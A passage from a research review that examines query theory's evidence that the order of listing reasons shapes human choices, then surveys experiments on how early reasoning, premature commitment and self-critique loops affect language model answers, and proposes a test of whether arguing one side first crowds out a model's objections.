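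Listing the reasons for waiting first raised the discount factor by .13 for people considering a delay and by .15 for people considering an earlier payment, an average of .14. Among people who listed their reasons in the same order, the wording of the choice made a difference of .20 in the top row of the table and .22 in the bottom row, an average of .21. In the natural order the two effects add up to the gap of .35 (.21 + .14). In the reversed order they oppose each other, which leaves .07 (.21 − .14). The asymmetry vanished because the reversed order offset most of the effect of wording, not because order had caused the whole asymmetry.

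These groups were small, with about 26 people per cell in the natural order and 30 in the reversed one. A significant gap in one order and a non-significant gap in the other don't prove that the gaps differ. A rough check based on the published statistics puts the difference between the gaps at .28, with a standard error of about .11. That difference is probably not due to chance alone, but the size of the order effect is very uncertain.

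### The missing reversal

Reversing the query order did not make people considering a delay the more patient group, though it should have if order were the only thing that mattered. Weber and colleagues suggest that the wording had already prompted silent queries in the natural order, which the instructions only partly overrode. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any remaining effect of wording to queries that nobody observed.

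The usual rival explanation is loss aversion, the idea that giving something up hurts more than getting it pleases. Loss aversion can explain the remaining effect of wording without any silent queries, but on its own it has trouble explaining the effect of order. Weber and colleagues point out that if the asymmetry came only from how much it hurts to give up an immediate certificate, listing the same two sets of reasons in a different order should make no difference. The table is consistent with both explanations.

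*Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses* (Appelt, Hardisty and Weber, 2011) extended the test to losses. Some participants imagined a gift certificate, as before, and others imagined a parking fine that they could pay either now or in three months. Thinking about acting now should increase discounting of gains, because people want to get money soon, and reduce discounting of losses, because they want to get a fine over with. In a first study with 607 people, listing more "now" thoughts, and listing them earlier, predicted heavier discounting of gains and lighter discounting of losses, by almost the same amount. This supports the theory, since the same account explains both results.

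The missing reversal is clearer in their second study, in which the researchers told people what order to list their reasons in. They combined the order score and the balance of reasons into an index of how prominent "now" thoughts were. In the natural order, the index was +.70 for people considering a delay and −.72 for people considering an earlier date. In the reversed order, it was −.63 and +.55. Although the thoughts had switched almost completely, the choices showed no significant asymmetry in either direction. The index exaggerates the switch somewhat, since half of it measures whether people followed the instructions. Even so, something other than the reasons people wrote down must also have affected their choices.

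Appelt and colleagues propose a stronger test in which people list more reasons for the alternative than for the default, or first practise starting with the opposite side. If the choices still did not reverse, silent queries would be a much less convincing explanation.

### Larger studies

Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, ran a better-powered test using a well-known problem about an epidemic. Participants choose between two programmes to fight a disease that is expected to kill 720 people. One will certainly save 240 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another version describes the same programmes by how many people will die. In the first of their studies to impose an order on participants' reasons, 71% chose the certain programme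 when the options were described by lives saved, and 43% when they were described by deaths.

This problem has no obvious status quo from which query theory could predict which reasons come first. Wall and colleagues proposed instead that a certain gain attracts people's first thoughts and a certain loss repels them. When people listed their thoughts freely, the order leaned in that direction. The difference in order scores fell just short of significance in one study (.40 against .14) and was clear in another (.45 against .01). A weakness of query theory is that the starting point differs from problem to problem, and researchers often have to find it by experiment.

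Once the researchers imposed the order, two studies gave consistent results. Among 534 people using the natural orders, the wording about lives saved multiplied the odds of choosing the certain programme by about 5.8. In the reversed orders, it multiplied them by about 2. The second study, with 576 people and a more vivid version about children with Ebola, found factors of about 5.2 and 1.8. Separating the effects of order and wording, as with the gift certificates, gives almost the same estimates for both studies. Listing the reasons for the certain programme first multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 1.7, which would turn an even split into 63 to 37. The wording alone multiplied the odds by more than three.

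Unlike Weber and colleagues, Wall and colleagues directly tested whether the effect of wording depended on order, and found that it did in both studies. They also had participants rate 19 emotions before and after choosing. No change in emotion predicted the choices, which counts against the idea that order affects choices by changing people's mood.

The best summary of this literature is *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 27 papers. It reports effects as Cohen's d, where 1 means a difference of one standard deviation. The wording of a decision had a small but reliable effect on the order of thoughts (d = 0.34). Manipulating the order reduced the effect of wording on choice from 0.92 to 0.39. If those two figures compare natural with reversed orders, as in the experiments above, the same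 arithmetic gives about 0.27 for order and 0.66 for wording.

Weber's experiment seems to have exaggerated the effect somewhat, as early studies with small samples often do. Reversing the order removed 80% of the asymmetry in that experiment, against 58% in the meta-analysis. But Wall's larger studies did not find a much smaller effect than the meta-analysis average. Converted to the same scale, their results are falls in asymmetry from 0.97 to 0.39 and from 0.91 to 0.34. Wall's participants probably make up about a third of the people in that part of the meta-analysis, so some agreement with the average is to be expected.

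Eric Johnson and Elke Weber, two of the meta-analysis's four authors, also helped to found the theory, and any selective publication of the original studies would affect the meta-analysis too. Preregistration would help, since it commits researchers to their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data. There seems to be no preregistered replication of the order experiments, successful or failed. A large one from a separate group, with few exclusions, would be more informative than another meta-analysis of existing results.

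### People who ignore the instructions

Excluding participants can affect the strength of the results in this literature. Appelt and colleagues dropped 338 of the 617 people (55%) in their second study. Most had failed an attention check, but 40 had listed the wrong kind of reasons first. When the researchers included the people who had failed the check, the patterns were similar but weaker.

Spälti and colleagues, who work separately from the theory's founders, had the same difficulty in a study of elections. Participants read about two candidates for mayor, and the researchers varied which one they labelled the incumbent. People preferred whichever candidate had the label. In the second experiment, some participants had to give two reasons for the incumbent and then two for the challenger, and others had to do so in the opposite order. The researchers excluded a hundred people, about 28%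 of those given an order, because they did not follow it.

Excluding participants who ignored the instruction could create the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Someone who strongly prefers the incumbent may find it unnatural to start with the challenger, and so ignore the instruction. If the researchers then remove that person, the remaining group has a larger share of people who already liked the challenger, and the incumbent's advantage shrinks even if order does nothing. There is some sign of this in the data, since the order of reasons correlated at .63 with the preferred candidate among the excluded participants. Wall's studies are less exposed to this problem because attention checks removed only 9% and 3% of participants.

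### When both sides get the same number of reasons

Spälti's experiment is still valuable because participants had to give exactly two reasons per side, so they could not list more for whichever side came first. The incumbent's advantage was d = 1.48 when people began with the incumbent and d = 0.49 when they began with the challenger, compared with d = 0.75 in a group that listed thoughts freely.

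Some of that difference may come from the exclusions. If the rest is real, a shortage of later reasons cannot fully explain it. The first two reasons may have been better, in which case order still displaced strong arguments for the other side. The reasons may have been equally good, but the first two had more influence because they came first (primacy). Or people may have settled on a candidate after two reasons and not let the other two affect their choice (commitment).

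An experiment to separate these possibilities would need blind ratings of each reason's strength, and new readers who saw the finished lists in both orders. In the experiments on mugs, certificates and mayors, the same person wrote and weighed the reasons, so generation order and presentation order changed together. Query theory's results therefore show that order affects the process as a whole, but they don't show which part it affects.

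### Reasons written after the decision

People may also decide first and then write down reasons that fit, in which case the order of their thoughts would result from their preference. In Spälti's third experiment, with 713 people, for example, when the descriptions included the candidates' political positions, participants listed reasons for the ideologically closer candidate earlier and preferred that candidate. Committed Democrats presumably knew which party they supported before listing any reasons. Similarly, Wall and colleagues found that calling a carbon charge a tax instead of an offset changed the structure of Republicans' arguments but not Democrats'.

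Weber and colleagues ran a third experiment to address this worry. Participants chose between certificates without listing any thoughts. About half of the 89 participants then saw 20 short sentences and pressed a key to say whether each was a reason from a decision like theirs. Five favoured taking the money now ("waiting is bad"), five favoured waiting, and ten came from unrelated decisions ("the mug is dusty"). People who had considered a delay were quicker to recognise the reasons for taking the money now, while those who had considered an earlier payment were quicker to recognise the reasons for waiting.

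Participants didn't have to justify anything in this task, so the result is some evidence that the two sets of reasons really differed in how easily they came to mind. But it is a single, moderately significant result (p = .027) from about 45 people. The task also came after the choice, so choosing the immediate certificate might itself have made "waiting is bad" easier to recognise.

Pogacar and colleagues told 831 students about an amusement park pass on sale for $90 instead of $100. Students who learned that they had missed a chance to buy it for $40 rated their likelihood of buying it at $90 as 4.95 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.67 for students who had missed nothing. Half the students listed their thoughts before giving this rating and half afterwards, and the order made no significant difference to the ratings. Listing thoughts freely therefore does not seem to distort the decision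 much, though the same result would be expected if the thoughts merely reported a decision that people reach anyway.

Experiments that randomly assign which list participants write first avoid this problem, as long as the participants stay in the study, because existing preferences cannot determine the order. Wall's two order studies therefore deserve more weight than any correlation between thoughts and choices.

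Imposing an order also risks what psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has to give reasons for waiting before reasons for taking the money now may guess that the experimenter recommends waiting, and choose accordingly. Weber's participants had a motive to answer honestly because they might receive a real certificate, but many of the other studies used imaginary choices. Researchers could check for a demand effect by telling participants that a coin toss had decided which list came first.

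### Is it really interference?

If writing one list weakens the next, the cause may not be memory. Weber and colleagues mention that people may stop sooner on the second list or find it hard to switch tasks. A tired participant would also write a shorter second list, whatever the first one was about. If the second list were just as short after a first list on an unrelated subject, the cause would be effort or switching, not the opposing reasons.

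Stopping early is unlikely to explain all the results, since both sides had two reasons in Spälti's experiment. We can learn little from that experiment about whether the second pair was harder to recall. Of the experiments here, only Weber's reaction-time study was designed to measure recall separately from writing, and according to the paper, difficulty with switching tasks could also explain its result.

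### The first advocate in a group

The corresponding pattern in groups, called a first-advocacy effect, is that a group tends to adopt the first position someone argues for. Weisband (1992) studied this effect in groups that met face to face and in groups that talked by computer.

A correlation between the first opinion voiced and the final decision is weak evidence that the first speaker influenced the group. Suppose four of five councillors already want to close Mill Street and they speak in random order. The first speaker will favour closure 80% of the time, and the council will probably vote for it whoever speaks first. To test whether speaking first matters, an experimenter could record each councillor's view in private and then draw lots to decide who opens the discussion.

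If it does matter, the cause may be that councillors react to earlier speakers. A councillor who meant to bring up the delivery lorries may spend their turn answering a point about schoolchildren, or may decide the matter is settled and say nothing. Output interference inside one person's memory is no longer the obvious cause, because each councillor arrives with their own reasons.

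## Experiments on one model's reasoning

A model reasoning alone can react only to its own earlier arguments. Most experiments on how the start of its reasoning affects the end use competition mathematics or multiple-choice science questions, where researchers can mark every answer right or wrong. There is good evidence that a bad start makes a wrong answer more likely, but nobody seems to have directly tested whether writing the case for one side weakens the case a model then writes for the other.

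### Faulty first steps

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied models that reason at length before they answer. Such models often write "Alternatively" when they change approach, so the researchers treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, and sampled 64 attempts at each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

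To test the first step by itself, they cut the reasoning off after it and made the model answer at once. They then compared this early answer with the model's answer after full reasoning, leaving out problems that the model always or never solved. For the DeepSeek model, final accuracy was 40% lower when the early answer was wrong.

A hard problem can make both answers wrong, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the first step caused the drop. The drop persisted when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty (43% for the hardest group and 33% for the easiest), but each group still covered a wide range of difficulty. An early answer can also be wrong just because the model had to stop halfway through a calculation.

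Their next experiment gave better evidence of cause and effect. They took a correct final write-up by the model, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new attempt. In a second version, they also changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. After each version, they added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. The DeepSeek model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

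The altered number must have caused these drops, because nothing else differed. But a polished solution with one wrong number is an unusual starting point, and it may be much more persuasive than an ordinary mistaken one.

The researchers also built a test from more natural mistakes, called LaBoR. It has 53 competition problems, each with a faulty first step written by the DeepSeek model. They kept only steps from which neither that model nor a related 14B model recovered. Most of the eight models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower when they continued from the faulty step than when they started afresh, a difference of about two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did not score lower.

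Natural mistakes therefore did much less harm than the planted solutions, but the models also had less accuracy to lose, since even the best solved only 47.2% of these hard problems. All eight are open models from 2025 or earlier, well behind today's best. The largest model's result suggests that stronger models may recover better, but one model and 53 problems are too few to establish a trend.

Liao and colleagues also used the predictive value of an attempt's opening to save computation. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many complete attempts and take a majority vote. They instead generated 64 openings of 512 tokens, had a separate model score them, and finished only the 16 highest-scoring ones. Across four models, this changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.1 points compared with finishing all 64, and generated just over 70% fewer tokens. Openings of 256 tokens worked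 less well, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge.

The opening of an attempt evidently helps predict how it will end. It is harder to tell from the saving how much the opening helps, because a vote among 16 random attempts may already be nearly as good as a vote among 64.

### When the first solution is the best

A reasoner should mostly keep its first answer if that answer is usually better than its revisions, so early influence is not always a fault.

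Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), found this pattern in reasoning models that solve a problem and then try other solutions before answering. They compared the first solution with the later ones, excluding cases where both were right. For Qwen3-32B on AIME problems from 2025, both were wrong in 79.9% of the remaining cases, only the first was right in 13.0%, and only the later ones were right in 7.1%. So when just one was right, it was the first about 65% of the time. For a 70B Llama model on graduate-level science questions, the figure was 96%.

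These figures mean that first solutions were more accurate than later ones. The difference in accuracy equals the share of cases where only the first solution was right minus the share where only the later one was right, because cases where both were right or both were wrong affect the two accuracies equally. This doesn't mean that the first solution was right in most cases, since in most of the remaining cases every solution was wrong.

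Later solutions may be worse because the model tries its most promising method first, or because they inherit mistakes from the text above them. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have the model carry out the later method in a fresh context. If the solution improved, the earlier text had been making it worse.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports the inheritance explanation. They inserted notes pointing out errors from the first fifth of the reasoning. While Qwen3-8B was still on its first solution, it properly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it refused to correct the error in 31.1% of cases and made what the researchers call a fake correction in 64.2%, changing the wording but keeping the faulty logic. Only about 5% of cases were left for real corrections. An early mistake seems to become much harder to remove once the model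 has built a whole solution on it.

Jiang and colleagues recommend improving the model's first solution and discarding later ones. Their method, RED, steers the model away from likely errors in its first solution and stops once repeated probes give the same answer. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 61.1% to 63.3% while using about half the tokens. Because RED also changes the first solution, this gain doesn't show how much the later solutions lowered accuracy.

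### How firmly the early text holds an answer

Another way to measure the influence of early text is to cut off a model's finished reasoning partway through and let the model complete it again. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, did this with five models on four sets of mathematics and science problems, keeping the first 75% of the text. Original answers that were right recurred in 45% to 96% of the new completions, depending on the model and the problems, compared with 14% to 62% for wrong ones. Right answers recurred more often in all 20 combinations of model and problem set.

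Even with the first three quarters of the reasoning held fixed, many wrong answers changed, although some must have changed to other wrong answers. Right answers changed less often than wrong ones, as one would hope if the model responds to the quality of its reasons.

Iwase and colleagues use this difference to weight votes, giving more weight to answers that recur. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and call the recurrence rates r_C for right answers and r_W for wrong ones. With enough samples, an ordinary majority vote finds the right answer if the model gives it more than half the time. The weighted vote needs only

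share of right answers > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

On a set of olympiad science problems, GPT-OSS-120B had an r_C of 66.0% and an r_W of 22.3%, which would lower the threshold from 50% to about 25%.

If a model gives the same answer again when it continues an earlier text, this is evidence that the text influenced the answer only if it happens more often than in fresh attempts. If a model answers 42 in 40% of fresh attempts, and also in 40% of completions of a text that originally led to 42, the text did not make that answer more likely.

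Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, traced how the influence of earlier reasoning on a model's answer builds up. Their puzzles ask a model to assign five items to five places under a list of exclusions, and each has two, four or six valid solutions. They cut the reasoning at every tenth of its length, sampled 16 completions from each cut, and measured how many gave the original solution, the one the uncut reasoning had reached. For OLMo, a 32B open model, that share typically reached 90% halfway through the reasoning on four-solution puzzles and 70% of the way through on six-solution ones. For gpt-oss-20b, it reached 90% only when the reasoning was 80% complete on both kinds of puzzle. Much of the rise came around the first tentative assignment, such as "Suppose E4 = V2". The share rose by 11 to 44 percentage points between the cuts on either side of that assignment, depending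 on the model.

These puzzles have multiple solutions, all correct, so a preference for one can't reflect its accuracy. The models mostly behaved as if they searched in a fixed order and reported the first complete solution they found. When Hou and Tang reversed the order in which a puzzle introduced the possible places, models gave the solution that such a search would now reach first more often, by 38 to 42 percentage points. This suggests that where a model starts its search can determine its answer even when it makes no mistake.

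### Premature commitment

Several studies try to identify when a model settles on an answer too soon, but they measure different things. *TopoBench* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, counts a premature commitment when a model starts with a provably wrong move and builds on it for at least three more steps. Other studies look for an answer that stops changing early, whether or not it is wrong.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, stopped two 32B models at eleven points in their reasoning, asked for an answer each time and recorded how often it matched the final answer. If agreement rose steadily, they classed the reasoning as progressive. If agreement showed little upward trend, typically because it was high from the start, they classed the reasoning as prematurely confident. A separate model then checked the reasoning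 for flaws. On common-sense questions, prematurely confident reasoning contained an average of 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 for progressive reasoning. The differences were proportionally much smaller on two of the other three sets of questions (2.78 compared with 2.50, and 1.14 compared with 1.05).

Settling early is harmless if the question is easy and the model knows the answer. But on the common-sense questions, even when the answer was right, 12.5% of prematurely confident cases contained a flaw, against 3.7% of progressive ones. On legal reasoning questions, the model also overlooked strong contrary evidence 4.5 times as often when it was prematurely confident. Of these results, this one comes closest to crowding out, but it is a correlation, and it concerns evidence given in the question, not objections that the model had to think of.

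Gai and colleagues also trained models to build confidence gradually. On hard problems in Countdown, an arithmetic game, this more than tripled accuracy compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, a gain of 42 percentage points. This is reasonable evidence that early confidence can cause poor reasoning as well as result from it, though the training may have changed other behavior too.

In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied only the wrong answers of models that answer questions about images. They called a commitment premature if the wrong option took the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and never lost it. This happened in 33.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors across five sets of questions. On average, the right option was slightly ahead before any reasoning (0.285 against 0.268), but the wrong one was ahead after the first quarter of the reasoning (0.285 against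 0.266).

About two thirds of the errors fall outside the 33.8% figure and developed in some other way. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate for correct answers, which may settle just as early. If they do, early settling does not suggest that an answer is wrong.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether evidence against the model's wrong answers was still available to it. They kept the written reasoning fixed and replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one. The original image still supported the right option more than the wrong one, even at the end, when the wrong option was ahead. The researchers then shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while it wrote the final answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers and made 1.4% to 3.4% of right ones wrong. In the corrected cases, the model had given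 too little weight to evidence it already had, rather than failing to produce a reason.

A model can also settle on an answer before it writes any reasons. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled answers, even with 4,096 tokens to think. A tool that interprets internal activity detected a leaning towards walking before the answer appeared, including in five of the six runs that ended in "drive". The evidence is preliminary, because the tool worked only when the researchers gave it the two options to choose from. If the tool's readings are right, the model overcame its early leaning in those five runs.

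Longer reasoning helped more in *DERELAB* (2026), which gave models evidence that conflicted with their earlier conclusions. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, but almost none in Qwen3-32B on one type when its extended thinking mode was on. Perhaps thinking helps a model use a contrary fact it has just read, but helps less when the model has to notice the problem unprompted.

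### Answer first or reasons first

Some researchers have changed the order directly by making a model write its answer before its reasons. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) used the car-wash question with a prompt that led the model through structured reasoning. The prompt no longer helped when the model had to state its conclusion first, as one would expect if writing out the steps helps the model reach its answer.

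*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) found the reverse when a model had to pick the one true statement among several about an image. Writing the answer first cut the task's error score from 0.092 to 0.050 for a 7B model and from 0.142 to 0.082 for a 3B one. The paper suggests that a model that reasons first also writes about the false statements, and that this text then influences its choice. Reasoning first seems to help when the model has to work out the answer, but may hurt when it could have read the answer directly from the image.

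Both experiments provide little evidence about questions without a correct answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) is more relevant because it used questions about support for affordable housing. Three models each answered 90 sets of prompts in three ways: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. When the explanation came first, Qwen 2.5 14B made the same choice as it had without an explanation 79.4% of the time, Phi-4 14B 70.3% and Gemma 3 12B 64.7%. For all three models, the choices matched more often when the explanation came second. Writing reasons first can therefore change a model's stated opinion, but the experiment did not control which side's reasons came first.

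### The missing test

An experimenter can plant an error in a model's mathematical reasoning and see whether the model recovers, but the decision about closing Mill Street has no error to plant. If listing reasons for closure keeps the model from raising the objection about lorries, the experimenter can't detect this from the final answer or from when the model settled on it, because the objection never appears in the text.

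*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers a helpful way to separate the possibilities. Let Q be the question, B the model's prior belief, R its written reasons and A its answer. Then

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

A model's belief can affect which reasons it writes and what answer it draws from them. Crowding out would affect the reasons, making those in the second list depend on which side the model argued first. The experiments on errors and early answers mostly measure effects on the answer.

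The query-theory studies set the order in which people listed reasons for each side, counted and rated those reasons, and linked them to the decision. No published experiment appears to have done all of this with a language model.

Several studies have come close to testing whether producing one argument makes a model less likely to produce another. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about everyday dilemmas and matters of opinion. The prompt told them to start with the side they agreed with, so the order followed from their preferences and the study can't show how order affects those preferences. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) gave models arguments for an answer, against it, or both. These changed how plausible the models rated the answer, but the models didn't generate the arguments themselves.

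Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, varied whether the query, a request for a judgment, came while the evidence was being presented or only at the end. Models responded differently from people, and newer models had stronger position biases than older ones. The experiment tested how models read evidence and did not require them to retrieve reasons of their own.

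### Would a model suffer interference?

Query theory's explanation, interference in memory, is doubtful for a language model because the parameters that store what it learned in training don't change while it writes. The model can also use its whole list at every step. Writing about schoolchildren can make it less likely to mention the lorries next, but can't erase what it learned about lorries in training.

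Hou and Tang came closest to testing this. They left one of OLMo's earlier solutions in the conversation and gave it the same puzzle again. The share of new answers that repeated the earlier solution rose by 15 percentage points when that solution was the model's usual one and by 33 when it was a less common one. They then added facts that only one of the other solutions satisfied. OLMo found that solution as often as it did in a fresh conversation, to within one percentage point, so repetition had strengthened a preference without making the alternatives harder to find.

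If writing one answer suppressed the others, the way recalling "apple" can suppress "plum", the added facts should have worked less well. But the facts also made the puzzle easier, which could hide a small amount of suppression. A council asking for reasons against closure also gives a much vaguer cue than those facts did, because it doesn't tell the model to think about deliveries.

Models do suffer from another kind of interference, which *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) describes as competition among related items within one context and distinguishes from forgetting caused by further training. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), a model reads a text that repeatedly updates an item's value and must report the latest one. After 100 updates, telling the model to forget the old values improved accuracy by less than 10 points, and its errors clustered around values just before that instruction.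 A model can therefore have the full text in context and still use it poorly. However, these tasks require a model to pick out one of several similar items it has read, whereas listing objections requires it to come up with new ones.

A model could still show the same pattern as people for other reasons, such as staying consistent with earlier text. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a list of fitness products that starts with a device for tracking progress, and many of the later ideas combine sensors with feedback. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that models kept returning to familiar ideas, and that asking for unconventional ones helped only moderately. Objections written after a list about road safety might likewise stick to road safety.

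Imitation of human writing is another possible cause. People who argue for a proposal often mention token objections after making their case, and a model trained on such writing may do the same. But writers also often concede objections first, so imitation could favour either list, depending on the kind of document the prompt resembles.

A fixed token budget or training that discourages long answers could also shorten the second list. The model may also avoid repeating itself. If it has already discussed the cost of new signs under the reasons for closure, it may leave that cost out of the reasons against.

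### How to run it

A direct test would use many decisions on which informed people disagree and on which the model's own recommendation, when asked directly, is close to evenly split. The experimenter should measure that starting point instead of taking it from human studies. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that, when the wording was emotionally neutral, every model it tested priced a ceramic mug lower as a seller than as a buyer, the opposite of the usual human result. Repeating the mug experiment on those models would therefore mean trying to explain an effect they do not show.

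For each decision, a random draw would assign every run to one of these conditions:

| Condition | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| For first | Reasons for, then reasons against, then a recommendation |
| Against first | Reasons against, then reasons for, then a recommendation |
| Separate | Each list in its own conversation; a fresh copy then reads both and recommends |
| Unrelated first | An equally long list on another subject, then the reasons for one side |

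The request for the second list should come only after the model has finished the first, so that the model can't save points for later. Half the prompts should ask about closing the street and half about keeping it open, in case the word "for" itself affects the results. Some runs should let the model give as many reasons as it likes, with plenty of room, and others should fix the number. If the effect disappears when both lists must contain six reasons, the first list was mainly making the second one shorter. If the effect remains, the reasons themselves may have become weaker.

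Someone other than the raters should remove phrases that reveal the order, such as "despite the benefits above", before the raters count the distinct reasons and score their strength. Suppose the model gives eight distinct reasons against closure in a separate conversation, seven after a list about gardening, and four after the reasons for closure. Writing any list first then accounts for the loss of one reason, and writing the reasons for closure accounts for the loss of three more. Raters should also record which reasons disappeared, because losing three trivial points matters less than losing the point about lorries.

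To link the missing reasons to the decision, a fresh copy of the model can read different pairs of lists. Let f be a list of reasons for closure, a₂ the reasons against that the model wrote after it, and a₀ the reasons against that it wrote separately. As before, V(s, t) is the probability that a fresh reader recommends closure after reading s and then t. The effect of crowding out is

V(f, a₂) − V(f, a₀)

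The reasons for closure are the same and come first in both terms, so presentation order can't explain the difference. If the probabilities are 70% and 58%, seeing f while writing the objections raised the model's probability of recommending closure by 12 percentage points. The difference could also be negative, because a model that has just read the case for closure may write stronger objections to it.

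An experimenter could test a model's commitment to its own arguments by showing it the same two lists under different markings, for instance as its own earlier words and as notes from the user, and comparing the recommendations. Any attachment must depend on the marking, because a copy of a model that receives exactly the same tokens computes exactly the same probabilities, whether or not it wrote them. Psychologists would instead compare people who wrote a list with new readers, since writing a list may attach a person to it. The marking may well matter. Liao and colleagues warn that a model may treat a faulty first step as a distraction if it appears in the user's message, and their results for closed models, which they could test only that way, differed from their main results.

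A model that reasons privately before writing may consider both sides even when asked only for reasons in favour, and the imposed order would then apply only to the visible text. Weber and colleagues raised a similar possibility, suggesting that silent queries had weakened their instructions. With a model, researchers can partly address this problem by running the test with private reasoning switched on and off and, where possible, reading that reasoning.

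The experiment would cost little compared with research on people. In the larger human studies, listing one side first shifted an even split to about 63 to 37. Detecting a shift of that size on a single decision would take a little over 200 runs in each order, and detecting a shift from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600, assuming an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. Extra runs on Mill Street would not show how order affects other decisions, so once the estimate for one decision is reasonably precise, it is better to use the remaining runs on new decisions.

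## Experiments on self-critique loops

In a self-critique loop, a model is prompted for objections just after it takes a position, which comes fairly close to the missing test. Researchers have mostly studied whether these loops improve accuracy, not whether the draft limits the critique. They have found that models often keep a wrong first answer after reviewing it, yet also often abandon a right one when they meet an objection.

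### Where the draft enters

Suppose the council asks for a recommendation on Mill Street and then runs one round of critique. If x is the council's question, the model writes three texts:

- a draft d, drawn from P(d | x)
- a critique c, drawn from P(c | x, d)
- a revision v, drawn from P(v | x, d, c)

The draft is part of the context for both later steps, and it changes the critic's task. Asking for the problems with a draft directs the critic to the sentences in it. If the draft recommends closing the street because children walk to school along it, the obvious objections are that few children do, or that a crossing would be enough. The draft doesn't mention lorries, so the critic has no sentence about them to criticise.

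*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) hints that this matters. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and asked the model to review them. Reviews in the same session caught 50% of the factual errors but only 20% of the omissions. Reviews in a fresh session, where the model saw only the finished piece, did no better on omissions (19%). Any text may therefore narrow a review, whoever wrote it, though omissions may also be harder to spot. A better test would compare a model's critique of a draft arguing for closure with the reasons against closure it lists when given only the question. None of the studies below made that comparison.

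### The early results

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), which introduced the term "Degeneration-of-Thought", had models reflect on their answers for five rounds. The models seldom changed their answers between rounds, even when the answers were wrong. This is weak evidence that the first answer caused them to repeat their mistakes, because they might have made the same mistakes in fresh attempts.

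Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the three-step loop without any outside feedback. After two rounds, every model had become less accurate on every set of questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions. Some other drops were only one or two percentage points, on samples of 200 questions. Earlier studies reported gains, but they used the known answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, so it could never change a correct answer to a wrong one.

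The wording of the critique request also mattered. GPT-4-Turbo scored 84.0% on the common-sense questions before any critique. After one round, its accuracy fell to 74.5% when the prompt told it to find the problems if its answer was wrong, but only to 81.5% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request acts as an extra prompt, which can push the model away from an answer that was already its best.

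Simple arithmetic makes a loop hard to profit from when drafts are good. If a share a of the drafts is right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × spoiling rate

where the repair rate is the share of wrong drafts that the loop puts right, and the spoiling rate is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, there are about 21 right drafts for every wrong one. A loop that repaired 40% of the wrong drafts and spoiled only 2% of the right ones would still slightly lower accuracy.

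*MatSciBench* (2025) tested self-correction on materials science questions. Across five models without extended thinking, self-correction fixed 233 wrong answers but made 342 correct ones wrong. It did more damage on easy questions (a loss of 2.6%) than on hard ones (1.1%). In 69.6% of the answers it made wrong, the main cause was the model objecting to correct work.

### Newer models

Later results are better, especially where the model can check an answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, which is hard to solve but easy to check. On this task, self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average, and in the worst case it changed 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On the other reasoning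 and knowledge questions, it changed up to 13.25% from right to wrong.

A small net gain in accuracy after self-critique can hide many changed answers. Claude Haiku's accuracy on expert-level multiple-choice questions rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but the model changed correct answers to wrong ones on 8.5% of the questions and wrong answers to correct ones on 11%. This looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. The model also revised too much when giving clues in the word game Codenames. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

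Stav and colleagues compared the loop with a single answer that used less computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from the criticism.

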